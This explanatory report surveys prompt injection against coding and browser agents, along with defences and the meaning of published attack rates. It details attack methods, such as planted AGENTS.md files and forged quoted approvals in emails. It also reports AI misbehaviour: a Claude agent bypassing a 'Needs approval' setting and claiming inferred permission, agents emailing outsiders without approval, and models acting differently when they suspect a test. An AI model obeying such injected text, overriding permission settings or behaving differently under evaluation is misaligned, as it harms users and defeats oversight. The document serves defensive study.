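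A user who agrees to trust a folder hasn't agreed to expose the whole disk. Claude Desktop and VS Code had a rule that confined a local page to its project folder, and users could reasonably rely on that limit. Forever's page got around it with a background script that the rule didn't cover. Anthropic responded inconsistently, rejecting Forever's report of 23 July but accepting one that Noma Security filed the next day.

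Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, argues that the prompt gives "zero protection" because a coding agent is useless in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He doesn't report how many people refuse, and his company sells software that blocks such attacks. His argument is still strong, because most people who want to do a task will agree to the prompt if refusing means giving up the task.

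Approval for a folder can also cover files added later. The coding agent Codex follows instructions in a folder's AGENTS.md file if it trusts the folder, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. Websites can save files to that folder without asking. Forever found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts.

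Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, and in about half of attempts Claude Code changed a setting that sent the user's login token to the researchers' server. They then used the token to take over the account. Coding agent users can avoid this particular attack by never opening the agent in the Downloads folder and moving each project to its own folder first.

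### Ways to ask less often

When users get too many approval requests, software can answer some of them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five products in May and June 2026 and found that most either asked the user constantly or let a language model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval for that.

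Claude let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool. When the researchers set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. Creating a draft does little harm and, by the table above, needs no approval. But a user who chose "Needs approval" for a more dangerous tool couldn't be sure of being asked either. It is worth testing such a setting with a harmless action before relying on it.

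The researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, for a user to revoke the agent's access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them. OpenAI's Codex was clearer about automatic review, which was off by default and could be turned off again at any time. When it was on, though, it applied to every tool in the session, so the user couldn't let it approve file edits and still be asked before the agent sent mail.

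Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. None of them defined rules precisely, enforced them with ordinary code, and required little work from the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the commercial products allowed this. Companies may have changed their products since the review.

#### Predicting the user's answer

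Wu and colleagues used their participants' answers to build software that predicts whether a person would share a piece of data. A language model receives the person's earlier decisions, some facts about them, such as their age group and how much they trust AI, and the decisions of people with similar habits. The software then outputs a yes-or-no prediction and a confidence rating.

The system matched the person's real answer 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. Without a record of a person's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. Even with a record, it reached only 49% for one participant with very mixed preferences.

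An accurate prediction may also be a bad decision, because the software learns from what people choose, and the same study found that they often share data an assistant doesn't need. The software also predicts only data sharing, where errors are quite different from errors in paying a bill. Prediction looks most useful for frequent, low-stakes requests, such as whether a music app may see someone's listening history. It shouldn't be used to decide whether to send a passport scan or approve an app.

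#### Limiting authority to the task

Sharma and colleagues propose that the user's request should itself serve as the permission. An OAuth scope can allow transfers, but it can't express "a quarter of my credit card balance, paid to the card company". In their example, the user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account:

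1. Both banks receive the user's request with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at Chase turns the request into a rule for the payment it should expect. From then on, ordinary code does the checking.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 and signs the answer.
4. Chase calculates from the signed balance that the payment should be $300 to Citi, and accepts exactly that. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

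The user approves one request in their own words and is asked again only if something departs from it. In the tests, all 100 tasks went through without further questions when the request gave every detail. The researchers also created 634 unauthorised calls by changing amounts or recipients, using tools the task didn't need, or skipping a condition. The system asked the user about every one of these calls before letting it through, though a user could still approve a bad call. Producing the rules cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

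Only 71 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, went through without a question. Many of the others left out details that the agent would have to find in something it read, such as a message from a colleague. The researchers tried rewriting these tasks to include the missing details. In a real product, the assistant would do this rewriting, and the user would have to check the new version before signing it.

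The system assumes that every service runs a language model and may read the user's request, which raises a privacy question. The test tasks were fairly simple and clear. Like Hossen's check, the system is more likely to stop a deceived agent than a written instruction is, because the comparison happens where the agent can't influence it. Both need the services to take part. Until they do, the user can get some of the benefit by naming the recipient, file or amount in each request and refusing any action that doesn't match.

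### A bad approval request and a good one

Suppose a user has asked for a summary of the day's email. One of the messages comes from a stranger and asks for the company's customer list, and the assistant is about to send it. A badly written request might look like this:

> **The assistant needs to use Mail to finish your task.**
>
> [Always allow] [Not now]

The user learns which tool the assistant will use but not what it will do. The claim that the task requires it comes from a model that has just read the attacker's message. "Always allow" would turn one hurried answer into permission for every later email. A better request would give the user what they need to refuse:

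> **Send this email outside your company?**
>
> To: orders@harlow-supplies.example. You have never written to this address.
>
> Attached: Customer list.xlsx, with 312 names and phone numbers.
>
> You asked for a summary of today's email. Your request didn't mention this address or this file.
>
> You can't take the email back once it has gone.
>
> [Don't send] [Read the full message] [Send this one email]

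Ordinary software should fill in the address and attachment in the approval request from the pending message, because the model could describe that message incorrectly. The user's answer should apply only to that exact message, so that any later change requires a new approval. The approval buttons must also be out of reach of web pages and other extensions, because simulated clicks worked on Claude's extension. If a product's requests look more like the first example, the user can limit the assistant to writing drafts and send each message from the mail program, where the real recipient and attachments are visible.

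## Protections in the model and limits outside it

An approval request comes after the assistant has already chosen an action, which may be the attacker's. Developers also try to stop attacks earlier, by training models to ignore instructions in web pages and emails and by scanning content for signs of an attack. Both measures make the model less likely to obey hostile text. Developers can also build limits into the software around the model to reduce the harm if it does obey.

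Training a model to resist attacks works on every site without any setup, and it can help even when the attacker wants something the assistant is allowed to do. But it only makes an attack less likely to succeed. A limit in ordinary code can block an action completely, however persuasive the hostile text is, but only if someone has written the right rule, and it doesn't prevent misuse of the actions that the rule permits.

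### Training, classifiers and checks on actions

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, rewarding it for recognising and refusing instructions injected into simulated web pages, including ones that sound official or urgent. OpenAI uses language models as automated attackers, which learn to find attacks that unfold over many steps, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. When they find a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains its agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring.

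Developers can also train a model to give instructions from trusted sources more weight than text from a web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that this training reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers have mostly tested the training on language models by themselves, not on agents that people use.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also have side effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared an open Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained this way. Each model acted as an email assistant that could send replies, but the user asked only for a summary, so neither should have replied to any email. When emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, the original model replied to 54% of them and SecAlign to 88%. Neither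 model sent anything in response to a set of more recognisable attacks, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55% of them, compared with 90% for the original. One explanation the researchers offer is that SecAlign had learned to suppress its response to familiar attack wording. SecAlign is a research model, so Claude and ChatGPT may behave differently.

A classifier sorts content into categories such as safe and suspicious. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's input for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Catching attacks without flagging too many harmless pages is difficult. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on pages from five sites, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean pages per site. None of the detectors had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed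 at most 1% of the poisoned pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, while DataSentinel missed every poisoned page on two of the sites.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information a classifier needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two of Meta's classifiers 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant had authority to act. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Whether such a claim is an attack depends on what the user has authorised, which a classifier can't determine from the email.

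A check on the proposed action has more information to use, because it can compare the action with the user's request. Claude's automatic approval uses a classifier to make this comparison. But that classifier can also make mistakes, so the check lowers the risk without setting a firm limit. Zenity bypassed all of Atlas's checks of this kind, but not the purchase limit in Atlas's code.

### Rules for web requests

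*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit agents that work in a browser. Useful rules about clicks are hard to write because a click in the same place can open an email on one page and delete it on another. Banning one route to a site doesn't help much either. When the researchers stopped an agent from opening a site directly, it could still get there through a search engine.

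Their system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, since an agent's clicks change an account only when they lead to such a request. It works in five steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each important request a plain name. On Amazon, one request might be "ViewCart" and another "PlaceOrder".
2. The website, an employer or another trusted party writes rules for these actions. One rule could allow the agent to view the basket, and another could allow orders below a set amount.
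3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the sites and the fewest rules the task needs. It sees only the task and the available rules, so a hostile page can't influence the choice.
4. The user confirms the rules, which then stay fixed until the user changes them.
5. ceLLMate intercepts every request from the agent's browser session and blocks those the rules don't allow, including requests to unrelated sites.

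Rules can also limit how many times an agent takes an action. With a limit of $50 per order, an agent could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can limit the number of orders as well.

To test ceLLMate, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue in GitLab, a service for storing code. Twelve scripts then attempted attacks such as deleting a project or creating an access credential, and ceLLMate blocked them all. Every attack needed an action that the rules forbade, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its rules but not that the rules would cover every attack. For example, an attacker could still have put a stolen password in a permitted comment. Page navigation took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate.

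Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose ceLLMate rules for 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. Each model chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Some errors gave the agent too much access, and others gave it too little. For a task that required creating a list and renaming it, for example, one model chose only the rule for creating lists, so the agent couldn't have finished. On 32 shopping tasks whose rules also needed a value, such as a spending limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how often ceLLMate would prevent an agent from finishing ordinary work.

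The largest obstacle is that websites would have to publish and maintain the sitemaps. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions. If a sitemap leaves out a dangerous action, it adds no protection against that action.

The prototype is also a Chrome extension, and it assumes the user has no malicious extension that interferes with web requests. Meng and colleagues rightly remark that a user with such an extension has bigger problems than prompt injection. But BragJack relied on an extension that could change network requests, and users can't easily tell such an extension from an ordinary ad blocker. Building ceLLMate into the browser would remove the assumption.

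### Tracking where data came from

ceLLMate doesn't track whether the text in a request came from a private email or a stranger's web page. Information-flow control does. The software labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label when it copies the data or combines it with other data. Before the data goes anywhere, the software checks whether the label allows that destination.

Two systems from 2025 apply this to agents: Fides, by Costa and colleagues, and CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. Meng and colleagues explain that both build on Willison's proposal to use two models, which keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to their accountant. CaMeL's approach would work roughly like this:

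1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to the accountant.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
3. Ordinary code runs the plan and labels the total as data from the mailbox.
4. Before sending the email, the code checks whether its rules allow the accountant to receive data with that label.

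An instruction hidden in the invoice could make the second model return the wrong total, but it could not add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

This approach needs tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", so it suits connectors better than browser agents, whose tools are clicks and keystrokes. It also works poorly when the user wants the agent to read a message and then decide what to do, because the plan can't depend freely on text withheld from the planning model.

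Wang and colleagues adapted labels to browser agents in SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises the text or calculates something from it, the result gets the same label. Before the agent types into another page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops the agent and asks the user. A user who wants their address copied from a shop to a chat can approve the transfer.

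The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. In most of their tests, the agent first handled private data on one page, such as a bank account, then visited another page where an attacker had planted instructions. BrowserOS leaked data with every model they tested. Even without an attack, it leaked data in every test where the user asked it to summarise a page containing a frame from another site. SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero in both cases. It did not significantly change scores on four sets of ordinary tasks, but the tasks took about 2% to 6% longer.

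The finding of zero leaks depends partly on how the researchers counted them. They recorded a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker had asked for, so a partial leak would not have counted. They also treated any transfer the user approved as legitimate, so the result doesn't show whether real users would refuse harmful ones.

The labels are another weak point, because the agent's own model works out which sources went into a piece of text, and an attacker can try to mislead it about this too. Attacks designed to do so raised the leak rate slightly. The software could instead label all new text with every site the agent had visited, but the user would then get warnings about many harmless actions.

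### Judging page elements by what they are

Labelling text by website also runs into trouble because one page often contains material from several companies. An advertiser's script can add a button to a shop's page, and the browser then treats the button as the shop's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, measured this on the front pages of 1,270 websites. Of the elements that outside companies had added or changed, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% to the site itself. (An element is a component of a page, such as a paragraph, link or button.)

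Browsers already limit what an element can do according to its type and origin. A paragraph can't send a request, for example, whatever its words say. But if an agent reads the paragraph and obeys it, the paragraph can in effect press any button on the page. Iqbal's system, INTACT, applies the browser's limits to the agent:

1. As a page loads, INTACT records which company's script added or changed each element.
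2. Ordinary code works out what the agent can do with each element, such as click on it or type into it, and what effects that could have.
3. The model considers one element at a time and decides whether the task needs it. It sees the user's request and a log of the actions chosen so far, but not the text of any other element.
4. Code rejects any action that the element doesn't allow. It also asks the user before acting on an element that an outside company added or changed.

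If a comment tells the agent to press "Delete", the model reads that instruction only while deciding what to do with the comment. The comment has nothing to click, so the instruction does not affect whether the agent presses the button.

Iqbal planted one attack in each of 1,091 real pages and simulated an agent that an attacker had already persuaded by telling the model to obey injected instructions. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and each of these would at most have led to a consent request. In most of these, the model chose to click a "Continue" button that the attacker had added, which looked like the next step in a form. A hurried user might approve that click too. But users would see few consent requests during ordinary work, since 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed none without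 an attack.

INTACT makes the agent slower and somewhat less capable. Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel could cut this to 12.5. The model also can't compare prices in different elements, a serious limitation for a user who wants the cheapest flight.

A language model judged whether the plans suited their tasks. On 3.7% of tasks, it rated only the conventional planner's plan suitable, and Iqbal treats this figure as the measure of function lost with INTACT. The true loss could be higher, because the judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, and left about a third of each planner's plans undecided. Iqbal didn't have an agent carry out any of the plans.

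INTACT also trusts whatever the website itself serves. Reddit comments come from Reddit's own servers, so a comment like the one that misled Comet would count as Reddit's content. The model would still read it separately from the rest of the page, but INTACT wouldn't ask for consent before clicking a link in it.

### The same attack under each protection

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a product page while they are signed in to their mailbox. A comment on the page contains instructions to find the latest sign-in code in the mailbox and email it to an outside address. The researchers didn't test this exact attack, so the table shows how their designs would apply to it.

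| Protection | Where it could stop the attack | What it needs to know | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | When the model reads the comment | That the comment isn't part of the user's request | The attacker finds wording that works |
| Classifier on content | Before the model acts on the comment | What attacks look like | The comment resembles an ordinary request |
| ceLLMate | When the browser contacts the mail site | Which sites and actions the task needs | The task includes email, and the rules allow sending |
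| Fides or CaMeL | When the plan has no email step, or when the code checks the recipient | The user's request, the source of the data and who may receive it | The agent works through clicks, which don't identify the action |
| SOPGuard | When the agent types the outside address into the mail site | That the address came from another site | The user approves the warning |
| INTACT | When the model decides what to do with the comment | What the comment allows and who added it | The comment contains a link that appears to come from the site itself |

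SOPGuard would stop this attack because the address's label doesn't match the mail site. The code's label does match, because the code starts in the mailbox and the agent types it into a message on the same site. If the attacker had sent the instructions by email, the address would also have the mail site's label, and SOPGuard would not stop the attack.

An attack by email would also be harder for some of the other systems to stop. If the user had asked for help with email, ceLLMate would have to let the agent use the mail site, and it would need a sitemap that distinguishes reading from sending. INTACT would treat the message as the mail site's own content, and it doesn't cover attacks that span several pages. CaMeL could still stop the agent from sending the code if its rules limited who could receive data from the mailbox.

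### What current products enforce

Chrome limits its agent by website. Meng and colleagues describe how Google's "Agent Origin Sets" separate sites the agent may only read from those where it may also write. In the example above, this would keep the agent out of the mailbox if Chrome judged the mail site unrelated to the summary. The limit is less precise than ceLLMate's, because permission to write on a mail site covers both filing a message and sending one.

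According to Iqbal, Chrome also hides frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. It doesn't hide content that an outside company's script writes directly into the main page, because that content has the main site's origin. In tests in early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another site. The filter may not have covered the mode they used, or Chrome may have classified the frame as relevant. Either way, users can't rely on the filter to hide everything from other sites.

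OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. It argues that filtering content is therefore not enough and that developers should also limit the damage from successful attacks. Lockdown Mode helps limit this damage because its restrictions on ChatGPT's requests apply even if an attack has manipulated the model.

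Some limits in Claude's extension are fixed, and others depend on judgement. The blocked site categories and an administrator's list of approved domains apply regardless of what the model has read. Automatic approval depends on a classifier, and manual approval depends on the user noticing a problem, such as Drive being added to the plan in Zenity's attack.

OpenAI also advises users to browse while logged out when possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* quotes OpenAI's example of a request to avoid, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." A more specific request gives the user or a checking program something to compare each action with, as in Hossen's check on access grants, but it doesn't restrict the agent by itself.

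### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that an agent may always be vulnerable if it acts without supervision. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the approval is a factual claim and the agent has to find out whether it is true.

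If the agent has no way to check whether a payment request is genuine, a genuine request and a forged one look the same to it, so it must pay both with the same probability, *p*. It wrongly pays the forged request with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add to 1. An agent that pays only 1% of forged requests must therefore refuse 99% of the genuine requests that look identical. Training cannot change this unless the agent gets more information.

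Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they don't prove an attacker can always make a forgery the agent can't distinguish from a genuine request. Whether an attacker can depends on what the agent is able to verify, for example by asking the user, checking a company record or requiring a digital signature from the head of the department. The researchers expect that attackers will keep finding claims these checks don't cover, particularly as agents take on more work without supervision. This prediction is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

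Their experiments show how an attacker can exploit a missing check. They had one model write emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three parallel runs. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacker got it to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that the attacking model hadn't revised. Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email, and the assistant treated the quotation as the user's instruction. An email program could detect this trick by checking whether the quoted message is in the user's sent mail.

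Agents also made mistakes when there was no attacker. In another test, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another that required writing to an outsider without the user's approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This is a good reason for users to state such limits in their requests, but Hossen's results show why they shouldn't depend on those limits when someone is trying to get around them.

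OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading, though it fits some attacks better than others. A forged approval could fool a careful employee, but an employee wouldn't obey white text hidden in an email or hand over a password because a puzzle rewarded wrong answers. Better training and clearer separation of sources could prevent many failures of the latter kind, even if forged approvals remain a problem.

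The claim that agents will always be open to some injections is compatible with OpenAI's reply that developers can limit the damage. When researchers tested ceLLMate and INTACT, they assumed that the attacker had already taken control of the agent or persuaded its model, and the limits still held for the actions they covered. But strict limits block legitimate work, so the user has to decide how much damage to accept for a more useful assistant.

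For example, a company could let an assistant pay each employee one travel refund a month, of up to $200, and only to the bank account listed for that employee in payroll records. A forged approval might still succeed, but the company would lose at most $200, and the money would go to an employee's account. A genuine $900 claim would have to wait for a person to approve it.

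## Testing the protections and reading published attack rates

Developers report how well an assistant resists prompt injection as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. The same model can score 0% on one test and 79% on another, so anyone using a published rate to decide whether to approve a connection needs to know what it measures. They can also run a small test of their own set-up.

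### What a rate depends on

An attack's success rate can vary greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. The test had 129 scenarios, with 10 attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios. The attempt rate is a better estimate of the risk when an agent encounters one hostile page, while the scenario rate is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

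A scenario rate rises with the number of attempts, and both it and the single-attempt rate vary with the kind of product. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

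Safeguards also help more in some products than in others. Anthropic's safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in a graphical interface. After 200 attempts in that interface, attacks had succeeded in 8 of the 14 test cases with safeguards (57.1%) and 7 of the 14 without them (50%), a difference of one case.

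According to VentureBeat, a developer who builds a browser agent on Anthropic's API doesn't get the safeguards behind the 0.5% rate. The 31.5% rate would have been more relevant to that developer. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which rate applies to their integration.

Attack rates also depend on whether the attacker adapts. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, so a model can do well on it and still be vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after each failure. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several such attackers, all automated. One adds random pieces of text to an injected instruction and keeps those that make the attack more likely to work. Another rewrites the instruction in ordinary language using only the model's replies, which is closer to what an outsider could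 do.

### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published attack rates for browser agents since August 2025. The 2026 figures in the table are for models using extended thinking, a setting that has the model reason at length before it acts.

| Published | Model and test | Unit | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Early Chrome extension, 123 test cases | Unclear | 23.6% | 11.2% |
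| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, 100 attempts per environment | Attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 scenarios | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| May 2026 | Same test | Scenarios | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 scenarios | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, 129 scenarios | Attempts | 3.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Same test | Scenarios | 8.5% | 0% |

The August figures, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, came from a mode that Anthropic didn't recommend, in which the extension acted without asking the user. It is unclear what the 11.2% attack success rate is a percentage of, because no whole number of successes in 123 cases gives that figure. Thirteen would be 10.6%, and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic may have run some cases more than once.

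For the November test, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques already known to work. The safeguards from the extension's original launch lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. New safeguards lowered it to 1.4%, and lowered the rates for three other Claude models to between 1.9% and 2.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of 1% would be a meaningful risk.

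The test changed between the 8.0% and 31.5% results, so the rise doesn't mean that Claude became easier to attack. Anthropic had professional testers find new attacks in more complex web environments because Opus 4.8 had almost reached zero on the previous automated test. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, scored 50.7% on the new test. A trend across the whole table would mix changes in Claude with changes in the test.

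Even the two safeguarded figures for Opus 4.8 aren't directly comparable. The 0.5% in May was about six successes in 1,290 attempts, and the 0.08% in July was one success. Between the two tests, Anthropic switched to testing with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards.

#### What the zero means

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports that no attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal". It is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt had an independent 0.23% chance of success, about one in 20 tests of 1,290 attempts would still record no successes. Attempts within a scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count scenarios, and by the same reasoning as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

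A count of zero successful attacks can also change when someone repeats the test. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without extended thinking in May, with safeguards on, but one did in July, with auto mode.

The attacks used on Opus 5 were probably not designed for it. Testers developed the May attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on other models, an approach that Anthropic says may miss weaknesses specific to those models. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are the same in both system cards, so Anthropic seems to have reused the attacks in July. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often. However, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

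The choice of model still matters if the safeguards are off or fail. Without safeguards, the July attempt rate was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Settings also matter. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, where its rate without thinking was 17.8%, but lowered its rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so a buyer should check the detailed results before treating it as safer.

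Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its published injection rate could be too low, though Help Net Security reports no evidence that this has happened.

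### What happens over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the results of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 0.5% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The table repeats the calculation for three of Anthropic's rates.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
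|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the calculation overestimates the chance of a successful attack when the same attack keeps failing for the same reason. At 31.5% per attempt, 10 independent attempts would have produced at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. The actual figure for Opus 4.8 was 62.8%, because attacks succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. In the graphical interface, a rate of 7.14% per attempt would have made success almost certain within 200 independent attempts, but in half the cases every attempt failed. Repeating a failed message another 100 times may therefore gain the attacker very little.

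The calculation underestimates the success rate when the attacker learns from failure. At the 0.67% rate that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured for unrevised emails, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 26% of scenarios. Their attacking model, which could revise its emails over up to 45 tries, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people, so a rate that looks acceptable to one user can still make a mass attack worthwhile. If 10,000 users' assistants each read one hostile email and the attack success rate is 0.5%, the attacker can expect about 50 successes. This average stays the same even if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, though the attacker may then get hundreds of successes on one occasion and none on another.

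### Willison's objection

When Anthropic announced its Chrome extension, Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks, although he praised Anthropic for being open about them.

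The objection to the number was sound in 2025. If one hostile email had reached each of 1,000 people using the extension in that mode, an 11.2% rate would have meant about 112 successful attacks. At the 0.08% rate in later results, the average would be less than one. So 11.2% no longer describes the current product well, at least for attacks like those in Anthropic's tests.

The published attack rates don't show the complete reliability Willison demands, and no test on a sample of attacks could. They also leave out other ways of taking over the extension. ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed let attackers send it commands through its own messaging feature, so even an excellent score against hostile web pages would not have ruled out either flaw.

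Claude's automatic approval only partly addresses his doubt about users. They no longer have to make some of the decisions he expected them to get wrong, but they also review fewer actions, so they have fewer chances to notice an attack.

### Figures from other companies

The other large developers' figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat compared their published safety documents in spring 2026 and found that no two measured the same thing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 (higher is better). If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. For someone connecting a mailbox to ChatGPT, a test of connectors is more relevant than a test of browsing. But OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, so the score may not show how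 well the model resists new ones.

Google claimed that Gemini 3 had stronger resistance to attacks but gave no number. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from. Meta reported that LlamaFirewall, a separate protective layer that developers can add to a model, cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks. Meta's result doesn't measure the attack rate for an assistant that people use.

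A test built by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers comes closer to measuring different models on the same scale. Participants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, and the test uses 1,130 that worked well across different models. According to Anthropic, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt rate, at 16.5%.

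Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because participants wrote the prompts while attacking it and other models. The ranking comes from a company that sells one of the models, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

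### Hostile instructions on the real web

An attack success rate matters only when an assistant encounters an attack. Two large surveys of public web pages found real attempts to plant hostile instructions, but neither established how often these attempts work.

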